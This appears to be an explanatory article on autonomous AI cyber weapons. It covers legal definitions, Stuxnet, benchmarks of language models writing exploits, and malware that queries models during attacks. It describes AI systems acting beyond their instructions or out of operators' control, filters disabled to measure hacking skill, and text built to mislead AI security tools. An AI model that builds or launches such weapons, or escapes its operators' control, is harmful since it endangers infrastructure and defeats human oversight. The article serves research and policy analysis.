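# AI systems that make weapons and act without human direction in cyber conflict

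## What counts as an AI system making and using a weapon on its own?

In autonomous cyber conflict, software breaks into, disrupts or damages an opponent's computers with no person directing it at the time. States have used limited software of this kind since at least Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010. Now that language models can write and run code, such software might also make the weapon. It could find a target's weak point and write the code to attack it, or even build other AI systems or design physical arms. People might order every step, set only a goal, or give no orders at all. International lawyers, military scholars and AI safety researchers have each studied parts of this subject using their own terms, and much of the disagreement over whether such weapons already exist is about how to define them.

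The terms for the parts of an attack are fairly settled. A cyber operation is any use of computers and networks to achieve something inside someone else's systems, from spying to destruction. Many operations start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. If the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control, although Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* notes that dictionaries also use the word for the flaw itself. The payload is the part of the attack code that runs once the attacker has access, for example to wipe files or change a machine's settings. Some intrusions need no exploit, because the attacker already has a stolen password.

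A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions and read the results. The ordinary software that gives the model these tools, along with memory and instructions, is called the scaffold. The same model can do much more with a good scaffold than with a poor one, so claims about what "the AI" can do in an attack are usually about the model and scaffold together.

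### Why "cyber weapon" has no agreed meaning

Loosely, a cyber weapon is software made or used to damage, disrupt or break into computer systems in a conflict, but no authoritative text defines the term. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard chose "cyber operations" over "cyber weapons", "cyber arms" and "cyber bombs" because the field had no standard terms. Official usage still varied when the legal scholar Lisa Cohen surveyed it in *Is ‘Cyberwar’ Fought with Weapons?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021). Denmark's military manual, Brazil and Egypt wrote of cyber weapons. Australia and the United States mostly avoided the word, and US Air Force instructions treated weapons and cyber capabilities as separate categories.

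Lawyers who work on armed conflict prefer the phrase "means and methods of warfare". Means are weapons and weapon systems, while methods are the ways of using them and tactics that involve no particular weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the phrase for the cyber operations that concern it, and so do Germany and Finland in their position papers. The phrase appeals partly because a government can use it without deciding whether a given piece of code is a means or a method. That choice affects, among other things, whether the code may lawfully cross a neutral country's networks.

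Michael Schmitt, general editor of the Tallinn Manuals (influential but non-binding studies of how international law applies to cyber operations), would classify all offensive cyber capabilities as methods rather than weapons. He reasons that a bomb destroys its target directly, while code only gets another computer to do something. Cohen finds this too crude. She would count a capability as a weapon if it is automated, can start the chain of events that ends in harm without a person stepping in, and can cause real harm, as its makers intend. A tool that only gives a person access to tamper with a water plant by hand would be a method.

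Her post predates AI agents, and her test has an odd result for them. Suppose an agent replaces the person who was tampering with the water plant. The break-in tool and the damage are the same, but no human step remains between the intrusion and the harm, so what was a method becomes part of a weapon. Under her test, autonomy is therefore part of what makes something a cyber weapon.

### Automated, autonomous, and the person in the loop

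Engineers usually call a system automated if it follows a fixed rule and autonomous if it finds its own way to a goal. The line between the two is hard to draw. Network defences already react to intrusions too fast for anyone to watch, and Vignard asks when such an automated response becomes autonomous. Her answer draws on machine learning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also draw on it in their standard AI textbook, where they describe an agent that relies on its designer's prior knowledge as lacking autonomy.

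Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence*, a paper for the Australian Army, rejects that approach. He calls a system autonomous if it can pursue its goal in its surroundings without a person steering it at the time, whether it learns or follows a list of instructions. Autonomy in this sense is a form of control that people exercise before they switch the system on. Because it comes in degrees, Haataja thinks labels such as "automatic", "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" are often too simple to help.

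The better view depends on the purpose. A country whose power grid has failed cares about who released the software, and Haataja's broad definition works well for that. An engineer trying to predict what the software will do next needs the distinction between fixed instructions and learned behaviour, which Haataja's definition leaves out, because fixed instructions are far easier to read in advance.

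Military writers also describe autonomy by the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene. The last two are hard to tell apart when the system acts quickly. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores the time an operator has to intervene, measured from when the operator can see an action to when nobody can undo it. If those moments coincide, the score for time is zero even if the operator has a stop button, and a supervisor who is formally on the loop is out of it in practice.

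### Four terms for the thing itself

The legal literature mostly uses the term *autonomous cyber capability* (ACC). Haataja defines an ACC as software that can work towards a preset goal without direct or real-time human control. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* (Stroppa, 2023) gives nearly the same definition. Another definition, used in writing on the laws of war, narrows the term to software agents that people program for specific tasks. All three definitions are very broad. Many ordinary firewalls meet Haataja's, for example, because they block traffic on preset criteria without human involvement.

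Nayak and colleagues define an *autonomous cyber weapon* more narrowly. A state authorises its deployment, and within those limits the system selects targets from a target set and chooses its own actions, without a person approving individual engagements. They list six operating modes: loitering (lying in wait), adaptive, self-replicating, multi-stage, attribution-evasion (hiding who sent it) and hybrid. The possible actions are to exploit, persist, steal data, disrupt and destroy.

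The definition becomes shaky when the paper applies it to past cases. It excludes the SolarWinds breach and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because forensic evidence points to human operators. It excludes the Colonial Pipeline attack because a criminal group carried it out, so identical software may or may not count as an autonomous cyber weapon, depending on who owns it. Yet it includes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, remarking that no operator reviews a target set continuously for five years. That is surely true, but a long stay inside a network does not show that software picked the targets, since human spies also stay for years.

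In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) use the term *military AI cyber agent*, or MAICA, for a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. They outline a possible design made up of modules. A state sponsor types in an aim, such as disrupting an election abroad. An operations module makes the plan and directs the other modules, including one that looks for vulnerabilities and one that writes exploits and malware to fit the target. As of mid-2025, when they wrote the paper, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a system.

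To count as a *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent* (HACCA), a system must run a whole campaign without human supervision, keep its own computing infrastructure going throughout, and reach at least the third of the five levels of operational capacity that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses to rank attackers.

| RAND level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation, up to |
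|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 person, $1,000, several days |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 person, $10,000, several weeks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates such as Conti and REvil, and insiders | 10 people, $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading states' standard operations, for example those of Iran or North Korea | 100 people, $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states, such as the United States, China and Russia | 1,000 people, $1 billion |

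OC3 corresponds to about ten experienced hackers working for several months. At that level, attackers move from opportunistic attacks to planned campaigns against well-defended targets. Unlike a MAICA, a HACCA need not belong to a state. It also need not have an operator, since the term covers systems that their owners can no longer direct or stop.

| Term | Who sets the goal | Who picks the target | Who approves the action | Does the system make its own weapon? |
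|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, as Haataja defines it | People, before they activate it | People, or the software on preset criteria | No one at the time | Not required |
| ACC, in writing on the laws of war | People, who program a specific task | People can validate targets beforehand | No one in real time | Not required |
| Autonomous cyber weapon, as Nayak and colleagues define it | A state, within a deployment authorisation | The system, from a target set | No one, for the individual engagement | Not required |
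| MAICA, as Dubber and Lazar sketch it | A state sponsor | The system | No one after the sponsor sets the goal | Yes, to fit the target |
| HACCA | An operator, or no one after a loss of control | The system | No one | Yes, and it can improve its own scaffold |

The approval column barely varies because everyone who uses these terms agrees that no person approves the individual action. The main differences are in the last column and in how much a person has decided beforehand. This is why people can truthfully say either that autonomous cyber weapons have existed for over a decade or that nobody has yet seen one, depending on which meaning they use.

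### Who designs the weapon, and who decides its use

Two questions separate the scenarios better than any of the four terms: who designs the weapon, and who decides its use. People may design the weapon, an AI system may design it and people approve the result before use, or an AI system may design it with nobody checking. In *directed* operation, a person approves the actions. In *delegated* operation, a person sets the goal and the system chooses the actions. In *undirected* operation, the system acts outside anything it was told to do.

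| | Directed use | Delegated use | Undirected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People design it** | Operators work through an intrusion by hand, as in SolarWinds | Stuxnet | An agent turns a human-written tool on a target nobody gave it |
| **AI designs it, people approve it** | A person reviews AI-written attack code and launches it | An agent runs a campaign with AI-written code that people have cleared | An agent uses cleared code outside its task |
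| **AI designs it alone** | A person approves each launch of code that nobody has read | A MAICA, or a HACCA under orders | A HACCA whose operators have lost control |

Only the bottom right cell describes a system that makes and uses a weapon on its own in the full sense. A system fit the cell to its left, at least on a small scale, as early as 2016, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held a contest for machines that attack and defend software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, found and exploited flaws in its rivals' programs and, as Haataja recounts, selected which teams to attack and which exploits to use. Mayhem was not a language model, and the contest used only software that the organisers had supplied for the purpose.

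The middle row is the least stable category because approval counts only if the person giving it can tell what the code does. If a reviewer approves thousands of lines of machine-written code only because it passed a test, the weapon belongs in the bottom row.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which reports attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It got onto computers inside the plant, changed the centrifuges' speed setting, and made the machines look to their operators as if they were running normally. The attack physically damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

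Stuxnet's makers could in principle send it commands through their own servers. But the plant's computers had no outside connection, so the makers had to write everything it would need into the code in advance. Once active, it spread, recognised its target and delivered its payload without anyone controlling it in real time. Haataja therefore treats it as an autonomous cyber capability (ACC), and it also passes the test for a weapon that Cohen sets out in Völkerrechtsblog. It belongs in the top row of the grid, under delegated use. It contained no AI in the modern sense, and on Russell and Norvig's account it would not count as autonomous at all, because it relied entirely on what its designers had built in.

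Nayak and colleagues put a number on how much control the operators kept. They score each case from 0 to 1 on how well the deploying state understands the system (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A), and weight the scores as follows:

Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

For Stuxnet that gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.44, the second-highest score among the paper's eleven cases. The override term lowers it most. By the paper's own account, the weights and scores are illustrative, and three separate runs of a language model scored the same cases 0.20 lower on average. The ranking still makes sense, because careful designers can understand and predict a weapon rather well yet have no way to call it back.

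An undirected act is one that no rule or instruction covers. Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz to machines in several other countries does not meet this definition, because on every machine it reached, it followed rules its designers had written. Those rules kept the payload dormant unless the machine ran a particular industrial control program. The designers had either failed to foresee where the rules would lead or accepted the risk.

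Haataja doubts that software can set its own ultimate goals now or in the foreseeable future. Systems can still fall in the right-hand column, because a system can act outside its instructions by pursuing its existing goal in a way that nobody authorised. An agent that works out its own methods has many more ways to do this than a worm with a fixed list. The same flexibility makes agents attractive as weapons. Haataja notes that most existing cyber capabilities need advance knowledge of the target's network, whereas a system that could develop its own strategy would need only the goal and the limits of the environment.

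### How lists of AI risks file the scenario

General catalogues of AI risk divide the subject differently. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, under "Malicious Actors", covers cyberattacks, weapons development and the use of weapons to cause mass harm, including malware, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another domain has separate entries for AI systems that pursue their own goals and for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the latter entry also lists weapons development and cyber-offence. An AI agent that writes an exploit and uses it without orders could be classified under any of the three.

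The classification matters because experts have rated each subdomain as a unit, in a survey covering 2025 to 2030 that Burnham describes in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Even with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, they gave the weapons and cyberattack subdomain a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. They also gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance. Without those efforts, the figure for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The two subdomains overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

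The 12% figure also doesn't distinguish between types of weapon, or between attacks that a person ordered and attacks that no one did. An expert thinking of engineered pathogens and an expert thinking of power grids could give the same answer for unrelated reasons. The worm NotPetya, which hit 65 countries in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. That is a tenth of the survey's financial threshold, so a purely digital attack would have to do about ten times as much damage to qualify on financial losses alone. The MIT database also labels whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional. Those labels could separate ordered attacks from unordered ones, but the experts rated the database's subdomains, which include both.

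## Can AI systems design cyber weapons?

The bottom row of the grid above assumes that an AI system can design a weapon by itself. Making a cyber weapon usually takes six steps. The maker finds a flaw in a program, judges whether an attacker could use it, writes an exploit, tests it, combines it with other exploits if needed, and attaches a payload. By spring 2026, language models had carried out the first five steps in tests on widely used software. There is much less evidence about the payload.

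### What a program can check for itself

Computers search well when they can make many attempts and easily tell which ones came closest. Finding flaws often works like this, because mistakes in handling memory tend to make a program crash. A tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the crashes. Engineers can also build a copy of the program that reports when it touches memory it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which proved real. A machine has more trouble confirming a flaw such as a login check that admits the wrong person, because the program keeps running normally.

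Judging whether a flaw is usable is harder. A program can confirm that a flaw is usable by running an exploit that works, but it can't confirm that a flaw is unusable, because a failed exploit may just have been badly written.

A model gets more feedback when writing the exploit, because the work advances in stages. An attacker typically turns a crash into the ability to read memory that should be off limits, then to write to it, and finally to run their own code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process into 16 capabilities that ordinary software can check. To test for a forbidden read, for example, the grading program hides a random number and checks whether the exploit retrieves it. A model can keep whatever worked and move on to the next stage.

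Testing an exploit also takes little effort, because the maker can run it against fresh copies of the target. But a copy may differ from the real machine, and an exploit that relies on a detail found only in the copy will fail elsewhere. Lee and Brumley therefore rearranged the program's memory between test rounds. Models made 429 submissions that depended on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit.

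When the maker of a weapon chains exploits together, a program can check after each one whether the attack has gained further access. For example, code on a web page might take over the browser tab with one exploit, then need a second to escape the sandbox, the barrier between the tab and the rest of the computer.

This kind of feedback is more limited for payloads. A program can confirm on a test machine that a payload wiped the files, but software alone can't show whether a new motor speed would wreck a centrifuge, the sort of knowledge Stuxnet's payload depended on. Lee and Brumley don't grade payloads, hiding from security software, or keeping access afterwards.

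### From solvers to competitions

Researchers automated part of this sequence well before language models could write code. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, built what they called the first system to find a flaw and produce a working exploit with no person in between. They began by defining an exploit as a condition that a computer can check. An input x is an exploit if

B(x) ∧ E(x) = true

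Here B(x) is true if x makes the program break a safety rule, such as writing outside the memory set aside for it. E(x) is true if x also hands control to the attacker's code. The system ran the target with unknowns in place of real input and collected the conditions an input must meet to follow each path through the code. It then passed those conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. Finally, it ran the exploit to check whether the attacker's code took control, because even starting the same program from a different folder can break an exploit.

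The difficulty is that a program with loops may have infinitely many paths. Avgerinos and colleagues added a precondition P(x) and searched only the inputs that met it, for instance inputs long enough to overflow some block of memory. The search misses nothing as long as every exploit meets the precondition:

B(x) ∧ E(x) ⇒ P(x)

A tighter precondition makes the search faster but may miss some exploits.

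The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking an average of 114.6 seconds each. Two used previously unreported flaws. Ten of the 16 needed no hints from the user, five needed a hint about the form of the input, such as that it had to contain an @ sign, and one needed a nearly complete input. The system also required the source code, handled only two families of flaw, and did not try to defeat common defences such as address randomisation, which moves a program's memory around so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. In *PhD Thesis*, a post about his later research, Heelan recalls trying a similar method in 2009. He found that it worked on some poorly protected devices but had too many limitations to be a reasonable way to produce exploits for real-world software.

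Three of the four *AEG* researchers later described Mayhem, which worked on compiled programs without their source code. A machine of that name won the 2016 contest described earlier, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that each team received the same 131 purpose-built challenges in the qualifying round. Seven machines reached the final, which was held on an isolated network. They scored points for protecting their own computers, finding weaknesses and keeping their software working. According to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours.

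DARPA (2016) announced the ranking and a $2 million first prize but did not say how many flaws the machines found or patched, so the announcement alone is not enough to compare their success rate with later results. Mayhem was due to compete next against human experts at a hacking convention, and DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said that any finish except last place "would be shocking".

For its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave the teams language models and used real open-source projects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest, describe a final in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. DARPA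 (2024) published the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gave those of the final:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That was about $152 for each successful task, meaning a proof that a flaw existed, a patch or a correct report. The finalists then looked for flaws in other important software for bonus prizes and had found 83 by the time the scheme ended in March, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

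The AI Cyber Challenge tested less of the weapon-making sequence than the contest nine years earlier did. Teams could prove a flaw with an input that crashed the program, and they didn't have to write an exploit. Patches earned three times as many points as these proofs because DARPA wanted tools for defenders. Five of the seven teams combined language models with improved fuzzers, so the results can't be credited to language models alone. The contest did show that the first step, finding flaws, works on real software at low cost.

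### Turning known flaws into exploits

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 begin roughly where the AI Cyber Challenge stopped. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 known flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw. It had one two-hour attempt to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret value as proof.

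For the tests, the AI companies disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests, and Wang and colleagues ran the target programs without standard defences such as address randomisation. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| Model | Exploits using the given flaw, of 898 | Exploits using any flaw | Given-flaw exploits that worked with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
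| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The best model exploited 17.5% of the flaws with defences off and 5% with them on. More time would probably have raised its score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low partly because they often ended runs early after judging that the flaw was unusable.

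The companies' filters also made a large difference. With OpenAI's default filters back on and ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88.2% of the runs before the agent had used any tools. The scores in the table therefore show what the models can do for someone who has special access or gets hold of a model without filters.

Lee and Brumley set fewer but harder tasks. They chose 41 known flaws in V8 and left its defences on, including the sandbox. Each model was given the patch that fixed the flaw and had three runs of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model output and one use of a tool. Mythos Preview gained full control in at least one run on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average cost of $204 a run. None of the eight models then publicly available did so in the standard set-up, although GPT-5.5 did for one flaw with OpenAI's own scaffold. Almost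 every model could reach the faulty code, but the public models were worse than Mythos Preview at turning a crash into control.

With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench* but only about 9% (17 of 185) of those in *ExploitGym*. The three runs and the patch explain part of the gap. The choice of flaws probably matters too, since *ExploitBench* took its flaws from a public list of V8 exploits, while *ExploitGym* includes crashes that may never have been exploitable. Neither figure is a general success rate for exploit writing.

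Anthropic's own account from April 2026 compares Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had both models write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that the next version fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic does not give the exact number of attempts needed to calculate precise success rates, and the test copy of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox. Even so, the increase from two to 181 successes on the same task is too large to be due to luck.

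Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security firms because of these abilities. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models of similar ability to be widely available within six to twelve months.

### Recombining, adapting and inventing

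Whether this counts as "design" depends on how much originality the word requires. In the least demanding sense, it means recombining known techniques, which models did in all the exploit tests above. Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as "a mostly mechanical process" of linking well-understood parts. Models may do some of this from memory. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. But Lee and Brumley found that models mostly drew on general techniques from their training data, much as a human specialist would, and did not copy finished exploits.

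In a more demanding sense, designing a cyber weapon means adapting those techniques to a target for which no exploit exists. The evidence that AI systems can do this became strong in 2026. In *ExploitGym*, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successes and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 used a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby; less often, it abandoned the supplied flaw and searched the program for another way in. Some of these flaws may already have been public, since the benchmark uses old versions of software. That doesn't explain the flaws Anthropic reported in current software, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws.

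*ExploitBench* reports the most original work in these sources. Publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and a person who had written an existing exploit once discussed a more reliable method, but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that method to build an exploit that worked almost every time, although, according to Lee, there was no public information about the technique. That reliability matters a great deal to an attacker who may get only one try.

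In the most demanding sense, designing a cyber weapon means inventing a new class of attack, as the first people to hijack a program by overflowing its memory did. None of these tests produced one. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview used known techniques, and that only the flaws and the ways of joining them were new. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. Such a model can still be dangerous, because an attacker needs only an exploit that the target hasn't patched, however unoriginal it is. Originality matters more to defenders. Standard defences work against known techniques, which is why they cut Mythos Preview's successes in *ExploitGym* from 157 to 45, but they might do nothing against a new class of attack.

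So AI systems can design exploits in the same sense that most human exploit writers do. They have not shown that they can design a complete weapon, because none of these tests required a payload suited to a particular opponent.

### Known flaws, false findings and chosen targets

The most obvious reason to doubt both benchmarks is that they give the model a flaw people have already found, along with either an input that triggers it or the patch. Real attackers often have the same help, however, because patches are public once released and many machines go without them for a while. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits starting from just a flaw's public identifier and its patch. One Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Historically, a skilled person would have needed days to weeks.

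Some evidence also comes from tests where the model had to find the flaw itself. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Mythos Preview caused a crash that gave it complete control of the program in ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The attacks were all reported after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview found and exploited every flaw in simulation, taking a notional $35 million. However, a smart contract is a far smaller target than a browser.

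False findings are a serious problem for defenders, who have to read every report. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but the claim that many are severe rests partly on extrapolation. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, human reviewers had checked 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Fewer than 1% of the flaws had been patched by then, so Anthropic kept the details secret and outsiders could not check most of them. Attackers have less reason to worry about false findings, because they can try an exploit on a test copy and lose only the cost of the run if it fails.

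Mythos Preview also failed in some cases. It found a flaw in the kind of software that isolates cloud customers from one another. The flaw let a guest program corrupt the host machine's memory, but Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, and it also ran the Mythos Preview trials in both benchmarks. Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts and graded with fixed rules, which left little room for favourable scoring. The check in *ExploitGym* was weaker, because only an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the Mythos Preview exploits had used the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues compared that agent with human experts on 58 runs, it was wrong twice, both times by accepting an exploit that used a different flaw. Correcting for errors at that rate could lower the score of 157 slightly, but it wouldn't change the ranking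 much. GPT-5.5, from a rival company, was not far behind.

Researchers picked the programs, set up the copies, wrote the scaffold and stated the goal, which is the strongest objection to the claim that AI systems can design cyber weapons. But in Anthropic's search for new flaws, the human share of the work was already small. A person supplied a program and one paragraph of instructions. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, separate agents examined them, and a final agent filtered the reports. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

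Choosing which program to attack falls far short of choosing an opponent. Someone planning an attack has to learn which software the opponent runs, which version, whether the attacker can reach it, and what damage would serve the attacker's purpose. The exploit tests provide the first three answers but don't address the fourth.

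## Could a cyber system also build new AI weapons or physical weapons?

Besides writing exploits, which each attack one flaw in one program, a cyber system might build other AI systems to attack with, or design physical weapons and get them made. Attackers have already built some AI systems for this purpose, because building an AI agent mostly means writing ordinary software and instructions for a model that someone else has trained. There is little evidence of cyber systems producing physical weapons. A person or machine has to handle the materials, and the software would need a way to arrange that.

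### Four ways to make an AI weapon

"AI that makes AI weapons" could mean four quite different jobs. The table ranks them from cheapest to most expensive, using rough estimates.

| What the system makes | Computing power | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that calls an existing model | A few requests to a model that runs elsewhere | A short written request | Hours to days |
| A scaffold or sub-agents for an existing model | Enough to run several agents at once | Instructions and examples | Hours to weeks |
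| A retrained version of an existing model | Specialised chips for days or weeks | Thousands of good examples or more | Weeks |
| A new leading model | Tens of thousands of specialised chips for months | Trillions of words | Months, after long research |

Attackers had reached the level described in the second row by 2026. AI systems also do part of the work described in the last row, but inside companies that own the chips.

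### Malware that calls a model

Ordinary malware carries a fixed set of instructions. Since 2025, attackers have tried malware that gets some of its instructions from a language model after it reaches the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five malware families with AI features. Attackers had used three of them in real operations. Four of the five use a model while they run. The fifth's only AI feature is text intended to mislead AI security tools.

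In June 2025, Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query an AI model during a live attack. PROMPTSTEAL sent fixed requests to an openly available model, which wrote commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. The malware then ran those commands without a person reading them first, so an AI system designed that part of the weapon alone. The model's contribution was small, though, because a programmer could have written the same commands beforehand, and the people behind the malware had already decided what it should steal.

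The model had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the usual two bytes each, storing them takes

32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 gigabytes

and compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 16 gigabytes. Few attackers could put a file that size on a victim's machine without anyone noticing, so the malware calls a model somewhere else. This has two drawbacks. The victim's machine needs an outside connection, which the computers at Natanz did not have, and the company running the model can cut the malware off.

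QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' login credentials, avoids the size problem by using AI tools the victim has already installed. The other two families were still experiments. PROMPTLOCK, a proof of concept for ransomware, has a model write the code that copies and encrypts files. PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code, and one version does this every hour. In the samples Google examined, the developers had disabled the part that would install the new code, and the program could not yet break into anything.

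Later malware used the model for more tasks. HONESTCUE uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs further malware. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that nobody had linked it to an attack campaign and that Google suspected one person or a small group was testing the idea. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, comes closest to being an agent. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns the next tap or swipe, and the malware carries it out.

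Early reports on PROMPTSPY described the model helping the malicious app stay open. Google thinks the developers intended wider uses, because the code takes the goal from a separate routine and could easily accept a different one. This inference is reasonable, but Google does not report seeing those uses. The operators choose the goal in every case, so this is delegated operation.

These cases are a poor guide to how common such malware is. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all call Gemini, and Google can see what people send to its own model. It would have much more trouble spotting malware that called a model on the attacker's own computers.

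### Agents that build agents

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. By September, Google had described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. ITPro reported that the attack used a system of several agents on an organisation's hijacked cloud infrastructure and compromised thousands of other people's credentials.

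This is the clearest of these cases of AI helping to make an AI weapon. The attacker supplied the aim and some of the method, through a prompt and ready-made playbooks for the agents to follow, and the software did much of the building. Few people could have built a system like that by hand in an afternoon.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes another multi-agent system, which Google found on an attacker's exposed server. The system was connected to several leading models and to others running locally. Google also found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for spying. Both are examples of attackers building weapons around existing models.

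Attackers can also give a model specialist knowledge without retraining it. Google saw some of them experiment with a coding assistant add-on that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerability reports from a Chinese website. The add-on gives the model this material while it works, which is much cheaper than retraining it.

Running many agents still costs money, and some attackers steal the computing power. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several break-ins in 2026 in which attackers used up the victim's cloud computing and model allowance. In the worst cases, they ran up $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. That would pay for about 4,900 exploit attempts at $204 each, the average cost of a Mythos Preview run in *ExploitBench*. It would cover only a small part of the cost of training a new leading model.

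Training matters because better models have brought some of the largest gains in skill, such as Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor on the Firefox flaws. An attacker who can only write scaffolds can run more attacks and run them faster, but is limited by the skill of the models other people have trained.

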